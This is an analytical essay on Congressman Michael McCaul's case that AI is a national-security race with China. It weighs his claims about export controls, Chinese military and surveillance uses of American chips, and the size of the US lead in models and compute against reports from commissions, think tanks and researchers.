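# Michael McCaul on artificial intelligence as a national-security race with China

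## McCaul's argument that AI is a race with China

Michael McCaul is a Texas Republican who has sat in the US House of Representatives since 2005. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is a race between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and that the winner will be the world's leading power. He therefore says the United States should stop selling China the technology that advanced AI depends on.

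McCaul's distrust of the CCP is older than his interest in AI. As a federal prosecutor in the 1990s, he handled the case of Johnny Chung, who pleaded guilty and then cooperated with investigators looking into Chinese money in the 1996 election. McCaul recounted the case in a 2020 speech, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Leader McCarthy, China Task Force Members Roll Out 2020 Report* (2020) gives in full, and said the investigation also uncovered a Chinese plot to obtain American military and satellite technology.

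McCaul chaired the House Homeland Security Committee from 2013 to 2019. He then became the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, and chaired it in 2023 and 2024. In 2020 he led the House China Task Force, a group of fifteen Republicans that Democrats declined to join. Its final report, China Task Force (2020), contained 82 findings and more than 400 recommendations. China sanctioned him in April 2023, when he visited Taiwan. In September 2025 he announced that he would not run again in 2026, so he leaves Congress in January 2027.

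### Chips and the rules of October 2022

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. McCaul has worried about this reliance on Taiwan for years. He told Fox News in 2023 that if China moved against TSMC, the Taiwanese firm at the centre of the industry, "either they own it or they break it". He had introduced the CHIPS for America Act in 2020 to bring some of the manufacturing to the United States, and it became law in August 2022.

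The other half of his policy is export control, meaning legal limits on selling goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules. It also decides who gets a licence to export "dual-use" items, such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced a large set of export controls on China. Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips, computers containing them, or items bound for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also covered some products made outside the United States. BIS restricted chipmaking machines too, and would presume denial of licence requests for Chinese-owned factories working above set technical thresholds, such as logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or more advanced. Americans also needed permission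 to help such factories. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds New Export Control Rules for China, Calls for Transparency*, McCaul called the rules "a step in the right direction" and said they would hit the CCP's core aims if BIS enforced them strictly.

### The argument in four premises

McCaul makes his case in pieces, across speeches, interviews and press statements. The following arrangement is a reconstruction and not his own:

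1. AI will decide which country has the most military and economic power.
2. The CCP seeks domination and would use AI for war and repression.
3. The United States is ahead, but it can lose its lead.
4. China depends on American technology, so withholding that technology works.

McCaul's clearest statement that AI will decide who holds power is in a committee speech of May 22, 2024, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024) prints in full. He was arguing for the ENFORCE Act, his bill to let BIS control exports of AI systems as well as chips. He compared AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and said AI would determine whether the United States stays the leading superpower or "gets eclipsed by China".

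He had not always given AI this role. His 2020 speech launching the task force report focused on espionage, the pandemic and supply chains, and did not mention AI. The report listed AI beside semiconductors and quantum computing as "crown jewels" that the CCP wanted. In the 2023 interview with Fox News, at the Milken Global Conference, he said that whoever first had quantum computing would rule the world. In the 2024 speech, he put AI alone at the centre. A year later, *The US Has a Game Changer in the Struggle for High-Tech Supremacy*, a National Review article by McCaul and Herman, again spread the emphasis across AI, quantum technology, undersea drones and hypersonic weapons. McCaul has been more consistent in believing that some technology will decide the contest than in saying which one. He may still be right about AI, but that claim needs its own evidence, and in these texts he mostly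 offers comparisons.

McCaul has hardly changed how he describes the CCP's intentions. In 2020 he spoke of its "hundred-year marathon for global and military dominance", and in 2023 of a hundred-year goal of "military and economic domination of the world". He cited no Chinese document either time. The China Task Force relied on ideological evidence, such as Xi Jinping's warning to party members that the Soviet Union fell because it lost its devotion to Marxism-Leninism. That is good evidence that the party is determined to stay in power, a more limited aim than ruling the world. McCaul's narrower claim, that AI chips can "supercharge weapons and state surveillance", is easier to test. He made it in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), when BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023.

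McCaul has warned throughout this period that America could lose its lead, and his warnings have become more urgent. The 2020 report warned of losing "the future". In 2025 McCaul and Herman called the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a wake-up call. In July 2026 McCaul led members of two House committees through a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Afterwards he said that China was "quickly closing the gap", which he puts at a few months, and that it was time to "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

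McCaul became more certain over time about withholding technology from China. "I think we need to take another look at export controls," he said in October 2020, adding that he did not want to get ahead of himself (Export Compliance Daily, *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls*, 2020). By 2023 he wanted to bar exports to whole sectors, such as AI and quantum computing, because a blacklisted Chinese company can change its name overnight. In April 2026 he spoke of "chokepoint technology" that China cannot build itself. He argued that the United States can "stop the CCP's progress" by cutting off the equipment and the people who service it (Rep. Michael McCaul's office, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026).

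The last two premises are in some tension. If China cannot do without American technology, and the United States has restricted it since 2022, then China should not be closing the gap. McCaul answers that China still gets the technology through lax licensing and from allied companies that sell it tools American firms may not. He could be right, but this makes it hard to refute the premise that China needs American technology, since any Chinese advance can then count as proof that the restrictions have gaps.

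### The space race and the Manhattan Project

"It's a race just like the space race," McCaul said at the Milken conference. "We have to win this one."

The AI race resembles the race to the Moon in mood, with rival political systems, high technology and national alarm, but it differs in the ways that matter for policy. The Moon race was run by two governments and had a clear end, reached in 1969. The Soviet Union also built its own rockets, so the United States won by building better ones. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, applied the comparison to export controls in April 2026, telling a House panel that selling China advanced AI chips is like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). But Chinese AI companies want American chips,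 whereas the Soviet Moon programme did not run on American rockets. Export controls therefore have leverage over AI that they lacked in the space race, so the American victory in that race is little evidence of whether they work.

McCaul uses the Manhattan Project to forecast how much AI will change: "this changed everything, and AI will have the same impact". Some of the project's history is awkward for his argument. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, despite far tighter secrecy than any AI company keeps, and was followed by a long standoff in which neither side could safely use its arsenal. The project also began out of fear of a German bomb, but the Germans turned out to be nowhere near building one.

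Comparing AI to the bomb fits oddly with McCaul's expectation that it will "permeate every facet of our economy". Chinese planners seem to prefer other comparisons. China's top economic planning body has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On that view, whoever uses AI most widely gains the advantage, and that takes decades.

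### Is "race" the right word?

Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz was already warning in 2016 about ceding leadership in AI to China, so the description of AI as a race with China did not originate with McCaul. Objections to the description concern where the race would end, who is in it, and whether China is racing too.

McCaul has defined winning the race in several ways. In 2023 he talked about getting to a technology first. In the 2024 speech the winner was "whoever sets the rules on its application". By July 2026 his aim was a decisive lead. These goals call for different policies, since setting the world's rules requires partners, while gaining a lead requires chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects to this picture of "a single finish line and a single victor". Who is ahead also depends on how winning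 is defined. The China scholar Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work), but his point was that other things matter too.

Brian Mast, who succeeded McCaul as chairman of Foreign Affairs, has the most interesting reply. He said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that AI helps to improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". On this view the race doesn't need a finishing line, because a small lead today grows by itself, which would be a strong reason to care about every month. But this is hard to reconcile with McCaul's remark six months later that China was quickly closing the gap, since a lead that grows by itself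 should widen. By June 2026, Sen. Banks's office's *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026) described the race as "indefinite", meaning that nobody wins it. Mark Beall (2025), another witness before Congress, wants America to "dominate" in AI but still concluded that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived".

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. McCaul talks almost entirely about the second. In his speeches, he mentions companies mainly as places where technology might leak out, and he has told the White House to put national security ahead of commercial interests. His position is coherent, since he can grant that private firms build the technology and still hold that governments will fight over the results. It is harder to reconcile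 a race between two countries with the fact that much of the "American" advantage belongs to allies. Taiwan makes the chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make some of the machines used to produce them. McCaul is well aware of this, and in April 2026 remarks published by his office, he backed a colleague's bill that would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking tools.

The sharpest criticism is that China is not in the race. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 op-ed for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that Beijing has never made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a national priority. Most of its influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. Its main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into factories and services, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.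 They say the race to AGI is between American companies. In a passage from his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," and adds that many who promote the story of a race profit from it, through investments or lighter regulation.

That last charge applies less to McCaul than to the industry. Nvidia has called the policy he bases on the race misguided, though other AI companies, including Anthropic, support it. The point about AGI also applies only partly to him, because he doesn't mention AGI in the Milken interview or the 2024 speech. He argues that AI is a strategic technology and that the CCP wants to lead in it.

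There is decent evidence for *that* claim, and Matt Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, presented the best of it to McCaul's committee in January. Xi called technology "the main battleground" of geopolitical competition in 2024. In April 2025 he told the party's leadership to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and that October he called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors. In December Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. A government that talks and spends like this is competing, whatever it thinks about AGI. But the evidence does not show that Beijing believes one side will win everything.

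Critics also fear that describing AI as a race could start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea takes hold. The dates support both sides. China's chip subsidies go back to 2014, and its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, so some of its ambition came well before the American chip controls. But every statement by Xi that Pottinger quotes came after the United States cut China off from the best chips in October 2022, so those statements cannot show how hard Beijing would have pushed if it could still buy them.

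## His claims about military and surveillance uses

McCaul's case for cutting off sales depends on what the Chinese military and police do with American technology. He says that American components end up in Chinese weapons, that China is using commercial AI to prepare for a war over Taiwan, and that AI strengthens the CCP's "surveillance state and war machine". Good evidence supports parts of each claim, but most of it comes from others.

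### The hypersonic missile

McCaul's usual example is a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. China tested one in 2021 that went around the globe. At first, he thought it "likely that U.S. software and tools contributed", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Responds to Reports China has Tested a Nuclear-Capable Hypersonic Missile*. By February 2023, he was saying without qualification that the missile "was built on the backbone of American technology", as quoted by McIntyre (2023) in *New House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Michael McCaul has China on his mind*. Later that month he went further, saying the test was "only possible through U.S. technology that was sold to them", in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

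The evidence fits the first version best. In 2021 McCaul named Phytium, a Chinese chip company. His Republican colleague Mike Gallagher, in *Gallagher Statement on Reports of Chinese Hypersonic Missile Test*, cited a Washington Post report that Phytium used American-derived technology to power a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. American technology therefore made a real contribution by helping Chinese engineers simulate the missile, but this doesn't show that the weapon contains American parts or that China would have failed without American technology. It also has little to do with AI, since modelling airflow is ordinary supercomputing.

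The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a chapter of its annual report, that Chinese talent recruitment had probably contributed significantly to the hypersonic programme. Chen Shiyi, for example, an expert on fluid dynamics, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, then returned to China and later directed a state laboratory that played a key role in developing the country's hypersonic glide vehicle. This supports McCaul's suspicion that China built on American knowledge, but a ban on selling chips would not have stopped Chen from going home. The commission also thought that tighter export controls were unlikely to affect future Chinese innovation in missiles, so stopping sales would probably not slow the hypersonic programme, which is McCaul's favourite argument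 for a ban.

He could have used a better example from the same chapter. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had identified 97 AI chips in public purchase records of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. American companies had designed nearly all of them.

### War over Taiwan

In his May 2024 speech for the ENFORCE Act, McCaul said the commission had reported that China was "using commercial AI advancements to prepare its military for a war with Taiwan". When he introduced the bill earlier that month, the press release used the milder phrase "a potential war over Taiwan" (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority*).

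The commission found that China "has made rapid progress in AI for defense applications by leveraging commercial advances". It added that the PLA seemed to want AI-enabled weapons to counter particular American strengths. Taiwan comes up only in examples later in the chapter. The PLA command that would fight over Taiwan had reportedly used a small ground robot from DJI, a commercial drone company, to train for urban warfare. China's navy was working on underwater drones that could watch for submarines, lay mines or reach the internet cables off northern Taiwan.

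McCaul joins the finding to the examples. The commission did not report that connection, but it is a fair inference because the chapter treats a war over Taiwan as the one the PLA mainly plans for. He also left out the commission's doubts. The underwater drones could not yet identify targets reliably, and the largest ran out of battery after 24 hours. China has also fought so few recent wars that it has little combat data for training military AI.

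Some of those doubts may be out of date, and aerial drones appear to be further along. According to testimony published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, Chinese drone companies were already world-class at flying AI-coordinated swarms, a skill that could carry over to the military.

In July 2026, McCaul led a war game about how such a war might start. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the scenario opens in the summer of 2027 with a massive Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. American officials cannot tell whether Beijing is bluffing, blockading the island or about to invade. Suspected Chinese hackers then attack the ports, freight railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem meant to preserve access for later. An AI agent trained on public material about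 both countries' cyber strategies simulated the attacks. The members of Congress had to decide which networks to defend first, and whether moving troops would deter China or make things worse.

McCaul told the participants that cyber "is always going to be a leader in any kinetic war", meaning one fought with physical weapons. Afterwards he said that Taiwan was "ill-prepared for this fight", militarily and in cyber defence, and suggested including cyber weapons in American arms sales. He also worried that China would soon have AI as good at hacking as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

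He had believed most of this for years. In 2023 he told McIntyre that a war would begin with cyberattacks on Taiwan and on the American power grid, that Taiwan could not fight alone, and that weapons he had approved for it still had not arrived. Politicians can learn from a war game which decisions they would face, but it is weak evidence of what China would do, because its designers choose the enemy's opening moves.

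The Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon hacking campaigns are better evidence that the danger is real. Rush Doshi, a China scholar, cited them in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025). The campaigns reached American telecoms and critical infrastructure, and both came to light well before any company had a model like Mythos. Better AI would make this existing threat worse, and export controls alone would not remove it. McCaul's own suggestion, to arm Taiwan for a cyber conflict, addresses it more directly.

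### The "surveillance state"

McCaul used the phrase "surveillance state and war machine" at a March 2024 hearing on export controls and again in his ENFORCE Act speech that May. His evidence in March was the Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. He said it had reportedly carried commercially available American technology, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024). But a balloon over American military sites is foreign espionage, and he did not connect it to AI. In May he gave no example of surveillance.

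This is odd, because AI surveillance inside China is the best documented of the things he worries about. The commission says SenseTime, a facial recognition company, worked with the government on tools to monitor and track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, across Xinjiang. The government supplied hundreds of thousands of facial scans, which SenseTime used to improve its software. Two-thirds of the investors in its stock market listing were state-backed. The United States has put SenseTime, the AI company CloudWalk and the camera maker Hikvision on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

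In a letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited research by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. The foundation reported that Chinese police were also building newer models, made by DeepSeek, into systems that combine surveillance data and try to predict crime.

McCaul's phrase also implies that surveillance and military uses of AI support each other, and sometimes they do. StarSee, a Chinese image-recognition company, builds software that helps the PLA spot foreign weapons, including American naval forces as far away as the Californian coast. But Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the commission that China's huge stores of face data have "limited relevance for military applications" such as missile targeting.

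Export controls can also do less to limit surveillance than McCaul implies. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang years before the chip rules of October 2022, and recognising faces takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. The controls might still slow the development of the next generation of surveillance systems.

### Military-civil fusion

McCaul wants to restrict sales to civilian companies as well as to the PLA because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian firms and research serve its armed forces. The commission explains how the policy works. In 2017 the PLA set up a unit in the technology hub of Shenzhen to run competitions and sign quick contracts with innovative companies. The CCP has committees inside many private firms, which give it influence over management. Most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment are private technology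 companies founded after 2010.

The Pentagon has a similar unit for buying from start-ups, so an army's use of commercial technology is not unusual. McCaul worries that a Chinese company may be unable to refuse to work with the military. He has described some Chinese buyers as "front stores for the Chinese military", and in 2023 he called Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC "military companies for the CCP". If he is right, an American seller can learn very little from the word "civilian" on an export form.

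Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China letter makes the argument in more detail. Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner and gave it technical help. DeepSeek was on no American blacklist, and there was no public sign that it was a military contractor. PLA institutions later began using its models. The letter concludes that military-civil fusion makes it "impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities".

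DeepSeek is a poor example of a military company in disguise, because it releases open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The PLA could have used them without any help from the company. The case better illustrates the simpler problem that an army can benefit from civilian AI even when nobody diverts anything.

Other evidence is more favourable to McCaul. The commission reports that CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA, only 22 of which appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. An exporter who checked only those lists would have missed more than nine in ten of these suppliers.

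But the PLA also goes to some trouble to get American chips, which suggests that the line between civilian and military still exists. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes shell companies, failed tenders and suppliers who could not deliver. The PLA would not need shell companies if it could take any chip in China. It is more accurate to say that a civilian sale may become a military one and that the seller often cannot tell. This is still a serious reason for caution, but the risk is a matter of degree.

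### Does the Chinese military want Nvidia's chips?

In December 2025, the Trump administration moved to allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. A month later, Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, without giving examples, that the chip would help the PLA with nuclear weapons, intelligence and surveillance, cyberwarfare, drones and other autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare, precision strikes, biological warfare, command networks, space warfare, and simulations for training and planning.

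Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks such worries are overblown. He has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of its own security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. He also argues that shutting Nvidia out would hand the Chinese market to Chinese rivals, as Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* recounts. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but his point about reliance is sensible, since no army likes to depend on its main rival.

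The PLA has kept asking for the chips anyway. WireScreen, a corporate intelligence company, studied more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 of them named specific AI chips. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177. In the largest contract, worth about $55 million, a military university on the Entity List ordered a computing cluster from a Chinese distributor. The New York Times, reporting on what seem to be the same records, found buyers in nearly every branch of the military, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

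*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, draws a similar conclusion from thousands of PLA documents. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signals. Other units wanted to use DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths or control groups of unmanned vehicles.

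These records support several items on Pottinger's list, including nuclear simulation, cyberwarfare, drones and command systems. The examples from WireScreen and the CSET researchers do not include biological warfare. A request does not show that anything was delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the documents also require Chinese technology, which is partly what Huang would predict.

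Huang is probably right that China can build a formidable military without Nvidia. It has already done so in missiles. But he goes too far in saying "we don't have to worry", since the PLA has spent years trying to buy chips it supposedly can't rely on. The amounts on record are small compared with a large AI company's purchases, and small orders are easy to smuggle, so McFaul and Bresnick's other reason for limiting sales is better. The PLA uses models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, so slowing those companies would slow the PLA too.

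### What is "military-grade AI"?

McCaul uses the term "military-grade AI" for what he thinks America should not sell. He applied it in 2024 to the AI systems covered by his ENFORCE Act, and used it again at the March 5, 2025 Homeland Security hearing where Doshi testified. The official transcript of the hearing is headed February 5, but its cover page and the senior Democrat's written statement both give the March date.

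McCaul told the hearing that he saw "no reason in the world" for an American company to sell China "military-grade AI technology". Nobody asked him what he meant by "military-grade AI technology", but he had just been talking about Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek, so the phrase now seemed to cover hardware as well as AI systems. He asked the witnesses for a quick yes or no on blocking such sales. Two said yes aloud, and he concluded, "Everyone agrees."

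He described the ENFORCE Act as a way to prohibit these sales, but the bill itself would not ban anything. It would let BIS act "without requiring BIS to do so", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024). BIS officials would have to decide which systems to cover.

The boundary between military and civilian use would be hard to draw because AI chips are dual-use. The PLA sought the same A100s that ordinary companies bought. Suppose Nvidia sells a thousand H200s to a Chinese cloud company, which rents them out by the hour. One customer might use them to train a shopping assistant, and another, a research institute whose name reveals little about its work, might use them to run a weapons simulation. The export form would be the same in both cases.

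To address this, the H200 rule requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users and forbids giving such users remote access, according to the House Select Committee on China. Enforcing that from Washington would be difficult. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had signed a deal for about $2.8 million of computing time with Paratera, a commercial provider. The chips stay in an ordinary data centre and the military sends its work to them, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. Chinese universities with military ties have also sought H200s, mostly in fairly small numbers. Some tried to buy them through brokers and others tried to rent them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*.

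So whether an H200 is "military-grade" depends on who is using it. If McCaul means AI built specifically for weapons, the phrase excludes the H200, and the United States has already refused to sell China arms since 1989. If he means any AI powerful enough to be useful to an army, the phrase covers the H200 and most of the advanced chips and models that American companies sell. Only the broader meaning fits the policy he wants, but it would require a much bigger ban than the one his witnesses were given a few seconds to approve.

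## His claims about who leads in AI

McCaul's argument depends on the United States being only slightly ahead of China in AI. In 2024 he treated American leadership as real but at risk from AI. When he used the phrase "wake-up call" about DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model in January 2025, he expressed alarm but did not say how large the American lead was. By July 2026 he was putting a number on the lead, and he described it in two different ways within the same week.

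### "Three to five months"

At the July war game about Taiwan, McCaul spoke of the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands, then said, "And we know China is three to five months behind us ..." The House Homeland Security Committee reprinted those words from the news site NextGov in a press release that also quotes him as saying "China is no longer months behind us in AI development".

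Taken literally, McCaul's estimate that China is three to five months behind conflicts with his statement that the gap is "no longer months". In the same sentence as the second claim, he also described China as still "closing the gap", which implies that it remains behind. The most reasonable reading is that three to five months was his actual estimate, and that "no longer months" was a loose way of saying the lead is small and shrinking.

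Read more charitably, McCaul may have meant that China was only weeks away from having its own Mythos. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos in early April, so a rival three to five months behind would match it between early July and early September. He may also have been thinking of Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Shen (2026) reported that week, in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". But McCaul mentioned neither point in the release, where he was talking about AI development in general.

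Whether McCaul's estimate in months is right depends on what "ahead" means. A country might have the most capable model, the most computing power, or the army and industries that use AI the most. His estimate fits only a lead in model capability.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing them with closed American models gives a rough idea of where China stands. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier.

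The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, but it has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which his method cannot count.

The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, McCaul's subject at the war game. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry and a colleague published in October 2026, uses the cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Both estimates convert a difference in scores into a difference in time, and they can both be right because Chinese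 models may be further behind at hacking than they are in general.

Britain's AI Security Institute had come closer to McCaul's figure in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. McCaul's estimate of three to five months overlaps with the lower, more alarming end of that range, and was defensible when he gave it.

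But all these figures may overstate how well Chinese models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not.

The evidence is mixed on whether China is "quickly closing the gap." By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, which looks like steady progress. AISI also saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow from a range of six to ten months, where it had been through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, so on that index China had gained no ground shortly before McCaul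 spoke. In November 2026 the China writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

The exact gap may matter less to the danger McCaul described at the war game than what a slightly older model can already do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, but a model half a year behind the frontier could still break into a browser with over 200 million users. A lead of a few months is therefore useful mainly as time for defenders to fix their software.

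### The gap in computing power

The American lead in compute is far larger. In June, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, presented a Senate committee with estimates of chip production in 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). The estimates are in "B300-equivalents", the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would do the same amount of computing. American companies would produce about 6.89 million and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, between 62,000 and 160,000.

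- Low estimate: 62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 0.9%
- High estimate: 160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 2.3%

So for every B300-equivalent from Huawei, American companies would produce somewhere between 43 and 111.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) give a newer estimate that is slightly more favorable to Huawei. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's total, but its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of an Nvidia chip from 2022. They estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's, and they expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

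These figures cover one year's production by one Chinese company. China also has foreign chips, so the figures exaggerate the gap in what each country can use. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Those ratios are a better guide to how much AI each country can train and run today. Huawei's output is more useful for judging how China would manage if it had to rely on its own chips.

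People in the industry disagree about whether China is catching up in chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then said it was "nanoseconds behind". In his January testimony, Pottinger answered him by citing remarks Chinese AI scientists had made a few days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap "might even be widening". Scientists who want more chips have some reason to stress the shortage, but Huang has a much larger commercial reason to play it down, and the production estimates support the scientists' view.

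### How both gaps can be true

Even if China has a seventh or a ninth of America's compute, its models can be only a few months behind, partly because training one model takes a fraction of a country's chips. Suppose a frontier model needs 5 units of compute, and one country has 70 units while the other has 10. Both can train it, so their best models would be almost equally good, but the first country would have 65 units left for experiments and serving customers, while the second would have 5.

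Chinese companies also save compute through distillation. Instead of developing abilities from scratch, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Distillation helps a follower stay close, but it is a poor way to take the lead because someone else has to build the stronger model first. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, since it requires only access to the American model.

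Smuggling makes up for some of the chips that China cannot make or legally buy. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. A letter from three conservative policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), refers to reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China.

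Chinese companies also rent computing time abroad, much as the PLA's logistics force did in China. Feith says they use data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Ashburn, Virginia. The US government moved to restrict this in November 2026.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese engineers are skilled. Osmonbekov reports that analysts credit efficient methods as well as copying, and the Institute for Progress, which favours tight export controls, accepts that DeepSeek matched the efficiency of its American competitors in 2025. How much each route contributes is hard to say, but it matters a great deal to McCaul because governments cannot stop a rival from writing better software, though they can try to stop smuggling, renting and distillation.

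### Who makes more use of AI?

The country with the best model may not gain the most from AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the best model. China is arguably already ahead in industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, notes that China installs more industrial robots than the United States, although many factory robots need little AI.

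Military use is harder to compare because armies do not publish test results for their AI systems. The PLA's purchase records show what its units wanted to do with AI, but not how well they do it. A military lead matters most to McCaul's argument about world power, and it has the weakest evidence on either side.

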